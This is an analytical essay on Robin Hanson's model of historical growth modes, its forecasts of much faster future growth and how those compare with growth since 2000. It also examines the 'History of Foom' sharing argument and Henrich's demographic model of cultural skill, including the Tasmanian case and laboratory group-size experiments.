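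The later restatements keep the forecast but are less clear about the 6.3-year doubling time. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that the economy doubles in about 15 years, and that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, with the economy then doubling in between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range makes more sense with a starting point of about six years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson had called six years the "real" industrial doubling time, which the economy was slowly approaching.

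Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode would begin are much less precise than his estimates of how fast it would grow. If the industrial mode ends once it has multiplied world product by as much as an earlier mode did, the CES model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, and the third uses the growth of brains as the earlier mode. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the four-term sum gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

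Hanson gave the example of a transition that people first notice in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before 2040. Hanson found it hard to see in detail how this could happen, but pointed out that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Even if the economy took two years to double, a new mode that lasted twenty doublings would be over in forty years, and physical limits might come soon after.

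Hanson's October 2000 version suggested faster growth than the May version, but with less confidence. The May abstract gave a doubling time measured in "weeks, not years". Hanson changed this to "days, not years" in the later abstract, but added that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it. In May, he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the October conclusion, which was that it "could see" one, with a doubling time of two weeks or less.

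### The record since 2000

Waiting for a new mode could take a century, but the CES model also implies a growth rate for the present. At the midpoint of the transition, in 2020, the old and new modes have equal weight. The growth rate is then the average of the two:

$$g = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.693}{909} + \frac{0.693}{6.3}\right) = \frac{0.0008 + 0.1100}{2} \approx 0.055$$

This is 5.5 percent a year as a continuous rate, or 5.7 percent compounded yearly, so output would double every 12.5 years. In the model, annually compounded growth also rises gradually, from 5.1 percent in 2000 to 5.9 percent in 2026, as the weight shifts towards industry.

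Finney doubted in 2000 that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson (2000) replied in the same thread that growth in the middle of a transition is only half its final rate, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half century was consistent with the model. This was a fair answer at the time, but it also meant that the model predicted faster growth in the years that followed.

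Growth has been slower. According to the IMF (2026), the world economy grew an average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019 and about 3.4 percent in 2024–25. The IMF forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026. *Gross world product*, an archived Wikipedia page, gives yearly figures for 2006 to 2016. Growth was near 5.5 percent only in 2006, 2007 and 2010, and 2010 was a rebound from the financial crisis. The chart in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* (2026) shows another fall in 2020 and a large rebound in 2021.

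Official statistics don't include De Long's allowance for new goods, so this comparison is a little unfair to Hanson. A fourfold gain spread over two centuries adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, and the table makes that adjustment in the model's favor.

| Period | Recorded growth | With 0.7 points added | CES model | Four-term sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–19 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
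| 2024–25 | 3.4% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.7% |

The CES model overshoots in every period, and the gap is widening. The four-term sum, which Hanson liked less, was close for 2000–19 but has been less accurate since. Its industrial mode had nearly taken over by 2000, so it implies roughly constant growth after that.

The slowdown was visible in the data Hanson used. In De Long's preferred series, world product grew by 5.6 percent a year from 1950 to 1970 and by 4.1 percent from 1970 to 2000. This has little effect on a fit to 54 points in which world product rises roughly 50-million-fold, because a percentage point of growth over two or three decades barely changes the logarithm of world product.

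A defender of the model could move the midpoint. If it falls in 2060, as the fit to the data before 1900 suggested, and the other numbers stay the same, the model implies growth of about 4.2 percent for 2000–19, close to the adjusted record. But it also implies that growth keeps rising, to about 4.7 percent by 2026. And if defenders can move the midpoint later whenever a decade's growth falls short, the 6.3-year doubling time becomes very hard to test. The better defence is that 25 years is a short time for a model that leaves out swings lasting centuries. World product fell for two hundred years after 1100 without ending the farming mode.

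I don't think the poor record is evidence against growth modes in general, because a constant industrial growth rate with some slowing fits the same years fairly well.

The problem affects the 6.3-year figure and the forecast built on it. At the 2026 growth rate, output doubles every 22 or 23 years, about 40 times as fast as under farming. Another 40-fold jump would cut the doubling time to roughly seven months, and a jump as large as the one from foraging to farming would cut it to about a month. Either would still be extraordinary, but this range is much wider and slower than the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

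### How Bostrom and Karnofsky used the model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Hanson's numbers to a wider audience. His essay *The Future of Humanity* (2007) mentioned that the economy's doubling time had dropped sharply several times, and that another drop this century could leave the world economy several orders of magnitude larger by 2100. The second page of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the three CES doubling times and the two-week forecast. Bostrom explained that the world economy was not yet doubling every 6.3 years, because the model treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry.

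Bostrom put little weight on fitting curves to past growth. A reader persuaded by the curves might conclude that only minds much faster than human ones could make an economy double in weeks, but Bostrom thought there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

The main historical argument in Karnofsky's series of essays was Roodman's, in which growth accelerates continuously and the fitted curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky used Hanson's model as a fallback in case better data showed separate growth modes instead. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argued that Hanson's extrapolation also points to a dramatic acceleration this century, with fundamental limits reached perhaps a few decades later.

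Karnofsky acknowledged that this argument is less straightforward than extrapolating a continuously accelerating curve. A list of past modes supports a forecast only if the next mode resembles the earlier ones in timing and speed, and there is no strong reason why it should. He still considered Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but thought the overall case would be somewhat weaker if it had to depend on that extrapolation.

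## What makes a period of growth a separate mode

Hanson's two models fit the same 54 numbers almost equally well, but one of them has an extra mode between 1730 and 1903 that the other lacks. A good fit is therefore a weak test of whether a period was a mode. Four stricter conditions follow from the definition of a growth mode and from how Hanson interpreted the curves:

- The growth rate of the whole economy changes, and it stays changed after the technologies of the day have finished spreading.
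- The way people make, keep, spread or use knowledge changes, as well as the list of techniques they know.
- The new process keeps its speed once it makes up most of the economy.
- Something explains why the mode could not have started much earlier.

If a change in the knowledge process were part of what "growth mode" means, the claim that modes differ in their knowledge processes would be true by definition. It is therefore better to identify modes by their growth and then check whether the knowledge process changed too. A period that met the other conditions without a change in its knowledge process would still be a mode, and it would count against the knowledge explanation.

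Small parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but Hanson observed that they almost always slow down as the size of the total economy begins to limit them. Phone makers can double their sales every year while few people own a phone. Once nearly everyone has one, sales grow about as fast as population and income. Very rarely, a process keeps its speed as it comes to dominate the economy, and the whole economy speeds up to match.

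*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests that a new mode appears when something unblocks a strong feedback loop. But such loops are easy to think up. For example, denser cities produce more inventions, some of which help people build taller buildings, which make cities denser still. If thousands of factors matter for growth, there are millions of possible loops, yet the post counts perhaps five transitions in all of history. Almost none of these loops, then, can change the growth rate of the whole economy, so finding one is weak evidence that a new mode is coming.

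### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. Suppose a technology doubles output over 20 years and then raises it no further. While it spreads, it adds 0.693 / 20, or about 3.5 percentage points a year, to growth. An economy that had been growing at 2 percent grows at 5.5 percent for two decades and then goes back to 2. Now suppose a better way of sharing knowledge permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth. The table compares output in each case with what it would have been otherwise.

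| Years after the start | Technology that doubles output once | One extra point of growth, permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 69 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 2.0 times | 7.4 times |

For decades, the technology looks like much the bigger event, so someone in year 15 could reasonably but wrongly announce a new era.

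Saving is the textbook example of a level effect. In the economist Robert Solow's growth model, a country that starts to save more builds more machines per worker, and its output grows faster for a while. But each extra machine adds less than the one before, so growth falls back to its old rate, as HET Website's *The Solow Paradox* explains. The country ends up richer but growing no faster. In a related model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), raising the saving rate from 30 to 40 percent lifts output growth by at most about one percentage point in the first ten periods and has no effect on it in the long run.

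*Economic Growth Models* (Lebre de Freitas, 2024) quotes a warning by Sachs and Warner that a level effect can look like a growth effect for long periods, because real economies may take decades to adjust. A speed-up should therefore outlast several decades, and preferably several technologies, before anyone calls it a mode. Industry meets this standard. By an estimate in IEEE Spectrum, the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, and the farming economy doubled seven times before it.

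Economists have also asked whether ideas and education raise the level of output or its growth rate (Dowrick 2004, *Ideas and Education*). In some theories of the 1980s and 1990s, a permanent increase in research effort raises the growth rate permanently. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, argued that American history contradicts many of these theories, because US growth rates show no large, lasting changes. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, added that the United States had increased both its research effort and the time people spent acquiring skills, while income per head stayed close to a constant growth trend from the 1860s onwards.

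A country can put many more people into research and schooling without starting a faster mode, though it may need the extra effort just to keep growth from slowing. Doing more of the same kind of knowledge work does not seem to be enough, so a new mode may also require changes in how the work is done.

### Why a mode could not start earlier

A model that just adds exponentials together doesn't explain why faster growth took so long to begin if people were already capable of it. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the model implies the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice.

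Hanson's four-term sum gives strange results when extended backwards. The industrial term becomes the largest in 1903, when it equals subsistence for roughly 7 billion people. Going back from there, it halves every 15 years, so by about 1400 it equals subsistence for one person. The farming term shrinks to one person's subsistence around 24,000 BC, more than ten thousand years before farming began. Before those dates, the terms represent fractions of a person, so something outside the formula has to start each mode.

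Hanson thought the simplest explanation was that a mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This makes sense for ways of sharing knowledge, because trade in improved seed needs enough farmers within reach of one another, and a specialist journal needs enough specialists to read it. *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, by Day and Walter, presents a more elaborate model in which population, technology and social infrastructure together determine when one phase gives way to the next, and societies can also collapse.

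Hanson also mentioned a version that involves luck. People stumble on the new mode at random, and a bigger economy gives them more chances. Let $Y$ be world product, growing at rate $g$, and let the chance of a breakthrough in any year be $kY$. Adding up these chances over the whole past gives

$$\int kY\,dt \approx \frac{kY}{g}, \qquad P(\text{no breakthrough yet}) \approx e^{-kY/g}.$$

There is a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough by the time $kY/g$ reaches 0.105, and a 90 percent chance by the time it reaches 2.3. Between those two points the economy grows 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. Hanson wrote that this version also predicts a transition at roughly some predetermined scale, but 4.5 doublings take about 4,000 years in a farming economy and about a million years in a foraging one.

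Farming began independently in the Near East and the Americas within a few thousand years. If chance alone had set the dates within a window of a million years, this would be a remarkable coincidence. A common trigger, such as the warmer climate after the last ice age, seems more likely. A minimum population density could still be part of the explanation, but separate regions would have had to reach it at about the same time.

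Industry originated only once, in Britain, and a threshold based on total population would wrongly predict China, which had far more people. The threshold would have to apply to something narrower, such as the number of people who ran experiments and read each other's results. But a historian who is free to choose both the quantity and the threshold can always find a pair that fits, so the explanation is testable only if someone fixes both before looking at the date. Luck may also have mattered in a different way. Roodman describes a model by Becker, Murphy and Tamura in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, and chance helps determine which.

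### The argument of "A History of Foom"

Hanson made the argument about sharing most directly in *A History Of Foom*, a blog post of January 2013. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive gain in ability.) It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Growth in broadly capable systems has sped up suddenly and permanently three times, with humans, farming and industry.
2. Many changes came at roughly the same time in each case, and one key change enabled the others.
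3. The key change was each time a better way to share innovations.
4. People looking for the next speed-up should therefore look for better ways to share innovations.

The post identifies much the same key changes as *The Growth Groove Game* and explains how each worked. Among early humans, reliable copying of behaviour let useful habits build up without any change in genes. Farmers traded seeds and animals over long distances, and because these carry an improvement inside them, the buyer didn't need to copy the breeder's behaviour in detail. At the start of industry, networks of farmers ran many small trials and reported the results through societies and journals. Similar networks later spread improvements in machines, which depend less on local conditions than crops do.

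Of the three speed-ups, only farming and industry appear in the record of world product. Finding a speed-up at the arrival of humans requires comparing human population with something else, such as the size of animal brains. The number of cases also varies between posts. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, from October 2022, counts four, beginning with natural selection. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* counts five, including an era in which genomes doubled every half billion years, starting about ten billion years ago. That is more than twice the age of the Earth, so the starting date must be an extrapolation. Only farming and industry are secure cases, and a feature that two cases share could easily be a coincidence.

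The bigger weakness is that Hanson picked the key changes after the fact. Each transition involved so many changes that almost any list of them will include a better way of sharing something. His choices have also shifted. In 2013 he said the key to farming was trade in seeds and animals. In 2022 he said it was a denser, more settled population, which joined scattered networks of travel, trade and conquest into one. His key to industry changed from farmers comparing trials to European scholars exchanging techniques in Latin and mathematics, with some help from fashion and noble ambitions. In the later post he admits that the most recent transitions are the least well understood. Hanson has kept the general idea while changing this many of its details, so it may be right, but it may also be loose enough to fit almost any history.

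There may not have been a single key change. Hanson's timing for industry has some support, since Freethink's *Why progress was so slow, for so long* puts the improvements in English farming at least a century before the Industrial Revolution. But the article describes a chain of causes: better farming freed workers for industry, the growth of London had been drawing people off the land since the mid-1500s, and foreign trade drove that growth. Choosing one of these as the key change is partly a matter of taste.

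A fairer test would be to take big improvements in sharing and see what happened to growth afterwards. Hanson did some of this in a note added to the 2022 post. Sex (which mixes genes from two parents), language, writing, and electronic computing and communication all look like major advances in how innovations arise or spread, but none seemed to change the growth rate at the time. Hanson suggested that they were necessary but not sufficient for faster growth. That may be so, but it weakens the forecast, because even if every past speed-up came from better sharing, another great improvement in sharing might not speed up growth.

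Sharing alone could also have sped up growth only so much. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the number of improvements people find times the fraction of the possible benefit they get from them. Better sharing can raise that fraction to 100 percent at most. So for sharing alone to produce a 60-fold speed-up, farming societies must have been getting less than 1.7 percent of the benefit of their own improvements. For the 250-fold speed-up at the start of farming, foragers must have been getting less than 0.4 percent. Fractions that low are possible, because a forager's trick might never have spread beyond a few neighbouring bands. But it seems more likely that sharing also increased invention, since people who hear of more ideas have more to combine.

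Hanson's farmers both ran trials and reported them. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, arguing that discovery and spread are hard to separate because natural selection and cultural copying both introduce variations as they pass things on. The reader also proposed better coordination, from multicellular life to states and global markets, as another kind of breakthrough.

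Hanson's own forecast about machines fits the argument awkwardly because it relies on making workers in factories. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that capital would then double in weeks or months. *A History Of Foom* suggests that whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, count as a form of sharing, because copying an entire mind would also copy its mental skills. By 2022 Hanson had come to doubt the forecast, partly because its fast growth did not come from better sharing. Whether emulations continue the pattern depends on whether copying minds is described as sharing.

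In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to the grouping itself. He argued in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson replied that the category came from the economics of growth, and that the cases all involve a sudden speed-up in a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. A later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Another writer had classed the same forecast with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true.

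Hanson's class has a better basis than that one because people can at least try to measure growth rates. But a shared growth pattern is an effect, and it doesn't establish the shared cause that the argument in *A History Of Foom* requires. Its only evidence for that cause is three choices made in hindsight.

### Fire, electricity, brains and the 58-year term

Hanson treats fire as an innovation that happened within a mode, but the population data can't confirm this. If fire doubled the number of people the land could feed over 100,000 years, it would have added about 0.0007 percent a year to the population. That is more than twice the normal foraging rate, and it would have lasted far longer than farming and industry combined. Such a burst would not show up in Hanson's series, which has only three population estimates for the whole two million years.

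The better reason for leaving fire off the list is that cooking and keeping warm are techniques that do not obviously make the next technique easier to learn. They let people get more out of their food and live in colder places. *A History Of Foom* mentions cooking only as something that helped early humans and may not have been essential.

The data on electricity are much better. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), ranks electric power above ordinary inventions such as a new machine tool, but below the three modes of production that define the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. American income data support this ranking. Roodman puts average growth in income per head at 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and the trend has been nearly constant since the 1860s, including the whole period in which Americans wired their factories and homes.

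Electricity could have contributed a lot to growth without changing the trend. At 1.7 percent a year, income per head doubles every 41 years, and each doubling needs a source. McDowell (2026) reports a scenario from the economist Charles Jones in which a general-purpose technology (one that most sectors use and that prompts further inventions) keeps growth steady until the next big innovation arrives. In that scenario, electricity would be one in a series of level effects, and the industrial mode would be whatever produces them at about the same pace.

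Growth in total output has been less steady than growth in income per head. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, so with income per head growing at its average pace, total growth would have fallen from about 4.6 to 2.4 percent. World growth rose for a time, and in De Long's series it was about twice as fast in the 1950s and 1960s as in the late nineteenth century. This was probably because industry was spreading to more countries, although world product alone might suggest that the age of electricity was a new mode. Roodman notes that growth faster than America's looks like catching up, and that in Japan it proved temporary.

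The growth of animal brains is the weakest of Hanson's modes. Hanson got their doubling time of 34 million years by combining two trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Relative size here means brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, so the rates add up as follows:

$$\frac{1}{50} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{70} \approx \frac{1}{34}$$

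But Hanson conceded that brain size does not translate very directly into world product. The measure is also a maximum rather than a total, so it can rise simply because there are more species, even if the typical brain stays the same size.

It is also unclear what changed in the knowledge process. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* credits natural selection, which spreads improvements through reproduction. But natural selection had been at work for about three billion years before brains existed, so it can't explain why a new mode would begin with them.

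Leaving out brain growth makes little difference to the forecast of how fast the next mode would grow, but it affects the forecast of when that mode would begin. When Hanson assumed that industry would multiply world product by as much as an earlier mode had, only the comparison with brains gave the CES model a future date. The estimate in IEEE Spectrum is similar. The next transition looks overdue if industry is compared with the two earlier human eras, and only the comparison with the 16 doublings of brain size puts it in the future, around 2075. Hanson's paper also counted doublings in another way that gives future dates without using brains, so the forecast doesn't depend on them entirely.

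That leaves the term with a 58-year doubling time in Hanson's first fit. Its growth rate of 1.2 percent a year is about 15 times the farming rate, which gives it some claim to be a mode. But it is the largest term for only 173 years, or three doublings, whereas farming and foraging lasted for seven to nine. Hanson also named no knowledge process for it, and the measures of science in the paper grew faster than it did. Scientific journals and societies doubled roughly every 30 years even between 1650 and 1750, before journals reached their 15-year doubling time. Hanson was probably right that the term only smooths a slow transition, since the CES model works without it.

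The forecast depends heavily on whether this term is counted. The four-term sum's slowest forecasts, doubling times of one and four years, are based on the speed-ups into and out of it. Without the term, the speed-up from farming to industry in the same model is about 57-fold, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to about three months.

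## Foraging: knowledge built up by imitation

Hanson attributed the foraging mode to reliable copying of behaviour. Such copying can produce cumulative culture, the anthropological term for skills and tools that people build up over generations by learning from one another, beyond what any one person could invent alone. Anthropologists have worked out in some detail how this could happen, but it is less clear when it began or whether it determined how fast forager populations grew.

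Making an arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small mistakes could ruin the arrow. Nobody is likely to work all that out alone. But a novice who watches a good arrow-maker can pick up most of it, and now and then a novice makes a lucky mistake or tries something that works better. If the next generation notices whose arrows fly straightest and copies that person, the improvement spreads.

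Most copying errors make the copy worse than the original, but a few make it better. A skill improves if learners can find and copy these rare successes often enough to make up for the many failures, and otherwise it decays.

### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich expressed this as an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He imagined $N$ learners who all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how widely the results spread. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail at the upper end. Statisticians use it for the largest value in a big sample, such as the worst flood of the year.

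The average of a Gumbel curve lies $0.577\beta$ above its peak, so the average learner ends up $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ below the expert. But the expert was the best of $N$ people, and on average the best of $N$ stands $\beta \ln N$ above the mean of their own generation. Putting the two together gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

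Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The skill decays if there are fewer learners than this. The table compares an easier skill ($\alpha = 7$) with a harder one ($\alpha = 9$), both with $\beta = 1$. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a chapter of an online tutorial, simulates both and uses a fall from 5,000 learners to 1,000 as its example.

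| Number of learners | Change per generation, easier skill | Change per generation, harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| Critical number | 616 | 4,550 |

After the population falls, people keep improving the easier skill, though more slowly, but begin to lose the harder one. Henrich used a fall from 4,000 to 1,000 people and described the harder skill as still improving slowly at 4,000, but by the formula it is already declining slightly at that size.

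A learner has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of outdoing the expert at the easier skill, and about a 1 in 8,100 chance at the harder one. In a population at the threshold size, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one person in a generation will do so. A smaller population still produces gifted people, but so rarely that the skill has declined by the time the next one comes along.

### The Tasmanian case

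People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, fewer than any other society known at the time. The Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and nets.

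The Tasmanians had apparently once made more themselves. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By 3,500 years ago there were none. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at around the same time, though some of the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

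Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and left out children and older people. Because men and women did different work, he counted only about 800 people as potential learners of any one craft. With that many learners, the model can account for both the loss of bone tools and the gradual improvement of stone ones. But Henrich chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for illustration, so his calculation shows that such losses are possible without establishing whether 800 people were too few to keep making bone tools.

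Some archaeologists argued that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them in a cold coastal climate. Henrich compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar environment ten degrees further south but had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn skin capes, and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools as simple as Tasmania's. This makes climate a poor explanation, although two isolated peoples are limited evidence for a theory about isolation.

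The strongest objection is that the Tasmanians kept harder skills than the one they are known to have lost. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, pointed out that the bone point is the only kind of tool we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that it was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to weave baskets and build waterproof shelters. If isolation made people lose the hardest skills first, they should have stopped weaving baskets before they stopped making bone points.

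The two sides disagree even about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians kept making, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim alongside and tow.

A possible answer is that the hard skill was whatever people did with the bone tools. Henrich thought that some of them were for making warm clothing, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and smeared themselves with grease. But the link to clothing is inferred from Australian customs and from studies of wear on ancient tools, so Tasmania is weak evidence for the model, even though it illustrates it well. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the criticism in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, where they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depended on it.

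### Whom foragers copy

Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill if children learned only from a parent or copied whatever most people did. If children copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Several field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. The model also leaves out the possibility that a group losing a skill will spend more time practising it.

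Henrich and colleagues answered that people first learn the basics from their parents and later copy somebody else if that person is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study found that boys learned to hunt from great elephant hunters and to heal from respected shamans. Among the Khanty of Siberia, sons learn to make skis from their parents and then adjust the design according to what works. It makes sense that people copy outsiders mostly in skills like elephant hunting, where some people are much better than others.

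Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If a learner copies the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Change is slower, but the critical number stays the same for any $p$ above zero. This formula treats learning from a parent as losing nothing on average, which seems generous if copying an expert usually loses a lot. If children lose just as much when they copy a parent, the critical population could rise, but to no more than $N^*/p$, because it is still enough for $N^*$ learners to copy the best person. If one learner in five does so, the easier skill might need about 3,100 learners instead of 616. The principle still holds, but whether any particular island had enough people depends heavily on past habits of learning that nobody can observe.

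The shape of the curve seems to matter less. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that an ordinary bell curve gives much the same result as the Gumbel curve, with a somewhat lower risk of losing skills when a population shrinks. The definition of a complex skill may matter more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size had a much smaller role when they defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Henrich and colleagues replied that population size still had an effect when the learners in that model copied the best person.

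### Group size in the laboratory

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, and then drew one of the two in each of 15 rounds. The game scored every design by how much food it would catch. After each round, the players saw their teammates' designs and scores and could change their own designs.

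Most players began with tools worse than the one in the video. By the end, players in the two largest group sizes, 8 and 16, had matched or beaten it. Those groups did about equally well, so the benefit of extra people may level off.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The argument was about the net, the more complex of the two tools. By the last round, nobody was still making nets in eight of the groups of two, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person playing alone would have chosen the simpler arrowhead 80 percent of the time. At that rate, if people choose independently, everyone will choose arrowheads in 64 percent of groups of two but in less than 3 percent of groups of sixteen.

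This is enough to explain why larger groups kept the net. Their members were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the net survived mainly because there were more people who might make it. That still supports the theory, since a skill can't be copied once nobody practises it, but it is different from learning better from a better expert. The improvement in the designs is more direct evidence that people did learn better this way.

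A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes. Most were in chains of eight "generations", in which each student looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built a new one. Over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.2 metres in the chains where students saw one plane. It rose by 0.2 metres with two planes and fell by 0.2 metres with four, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Students who worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.4 metres.

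The larger groups did contain better planes to copy. But students had to look at all of them, good and bad, and the more they saw, the less closely their own planes resembled the earlier ones. Fay and colleagues suspected that the students had too much to keep in mind at once. In Derex's game, players could see the scores and concentrate on the best design. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments by four research teams in which larger groups did better. Larger groups seem to help when people can easily tell whom to copy, which is an assumption of Henrich's model.

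### Toolkits and networks outside the laboratory

If the theory holds for real societies, larger populations should have more varied and complicated tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported the prediction. One covered 10 societies in Oceania that fished and farmed, and the other covered 45 small-scale food-producing societies from several continents. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found the predicted pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders.

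The best evidence that population size affects technology comes from people who produce their food, which is a problem for a theory about how foragers accumulated knowledge. Among foragers, the main predictor seems to be risk. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, the danger of running out of food predicted the complexity of their tools better than population density did.

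Henrich and colleagues replied that the forager studies had counted the population of each group, whereas the model depends on how many people learn from one another, which can be far more. The studies treated many native peoples of western North America as separate cases, although they traded baskets, bows and obsidian, and some shared a shell currency. This is like comparing the number of tools in different American cities and expecting the bigger cities to have more.

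The population estimates are also unreliable. For 15 Californian groups, Henrich and colleagues compared the estimates behind most of the negative results with an older review of the census evidence. The two agreed on only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gave 360 people and the other 3,900. Several of the negative studies also used the same or nearly the same data, so their results aren't independent.

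These are good reasons to distrust the negative results, but they aren't evidence for the theory. If researchers can't say how many people shared knowledge, they can't test the theory on foragers. Specialization could also explain the contrast with farmers. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies tend to have more specialists, who can spend longer mastering one craft, and neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this.

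Studies of who meets whom are more promising than head counts. Henrich and colleagues cite work showing that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn about toolmaking and other things from people well beyond their parents and band. A forager in a band of a few dozen could therefore draw on the skills of a much larger population.

But too much contact can slow innovation. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could improve an existing design or combine designs that had developed separately. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's work tended to settle on similar designs and innovated more slowly than less connected groups. In models that allow such combinations, knowledge accumulates fastest with moderate contact, enough to keep skills from dying out but not so much that everyone does the same thing. Scattered bands that meet occasionally might come close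 to this level of contact. But a hard skill may take many demonstrations to learn, and an occasional visitor might not stay long enough to teach it.

### From better skills to more people

Henrich's equation describes skill, while growth modes are measured by population or output. Relating the two raises a problem that the debate over Tasmania doesn't address. Once a population exceeds the critical number, skill improves by the same amount every generation, without limit. If this made each generation just 1 percent better at getting food, and population grew in proportion, population would double about every 1,700 years, assuming 25-year generations. The estimated doubling time for foragers is roughly 250,000 years, so they can't have been improving steadily at anything like that rate.

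Mesoudi suggested a change that helps. As a skill gets more complicated, copying it gets harder, so $\alpha$ should rise with the level of skill. In the simplest version $\alpha = c\bar z$, where $c$ is a constant, and skill stops rising when gains and losses balance:

$$\bar z^* = \frac{\beta}{c}\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Population size now has a level effect, determining how much skill people can maintain. Going from 1,000 learners to 5,000 raises that level by about 21 percent, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $c$, and skill stops improving once it reaches the new level. For foragers to keep growing, each gain in skill would have had to feed enough extra people to support the next gain.

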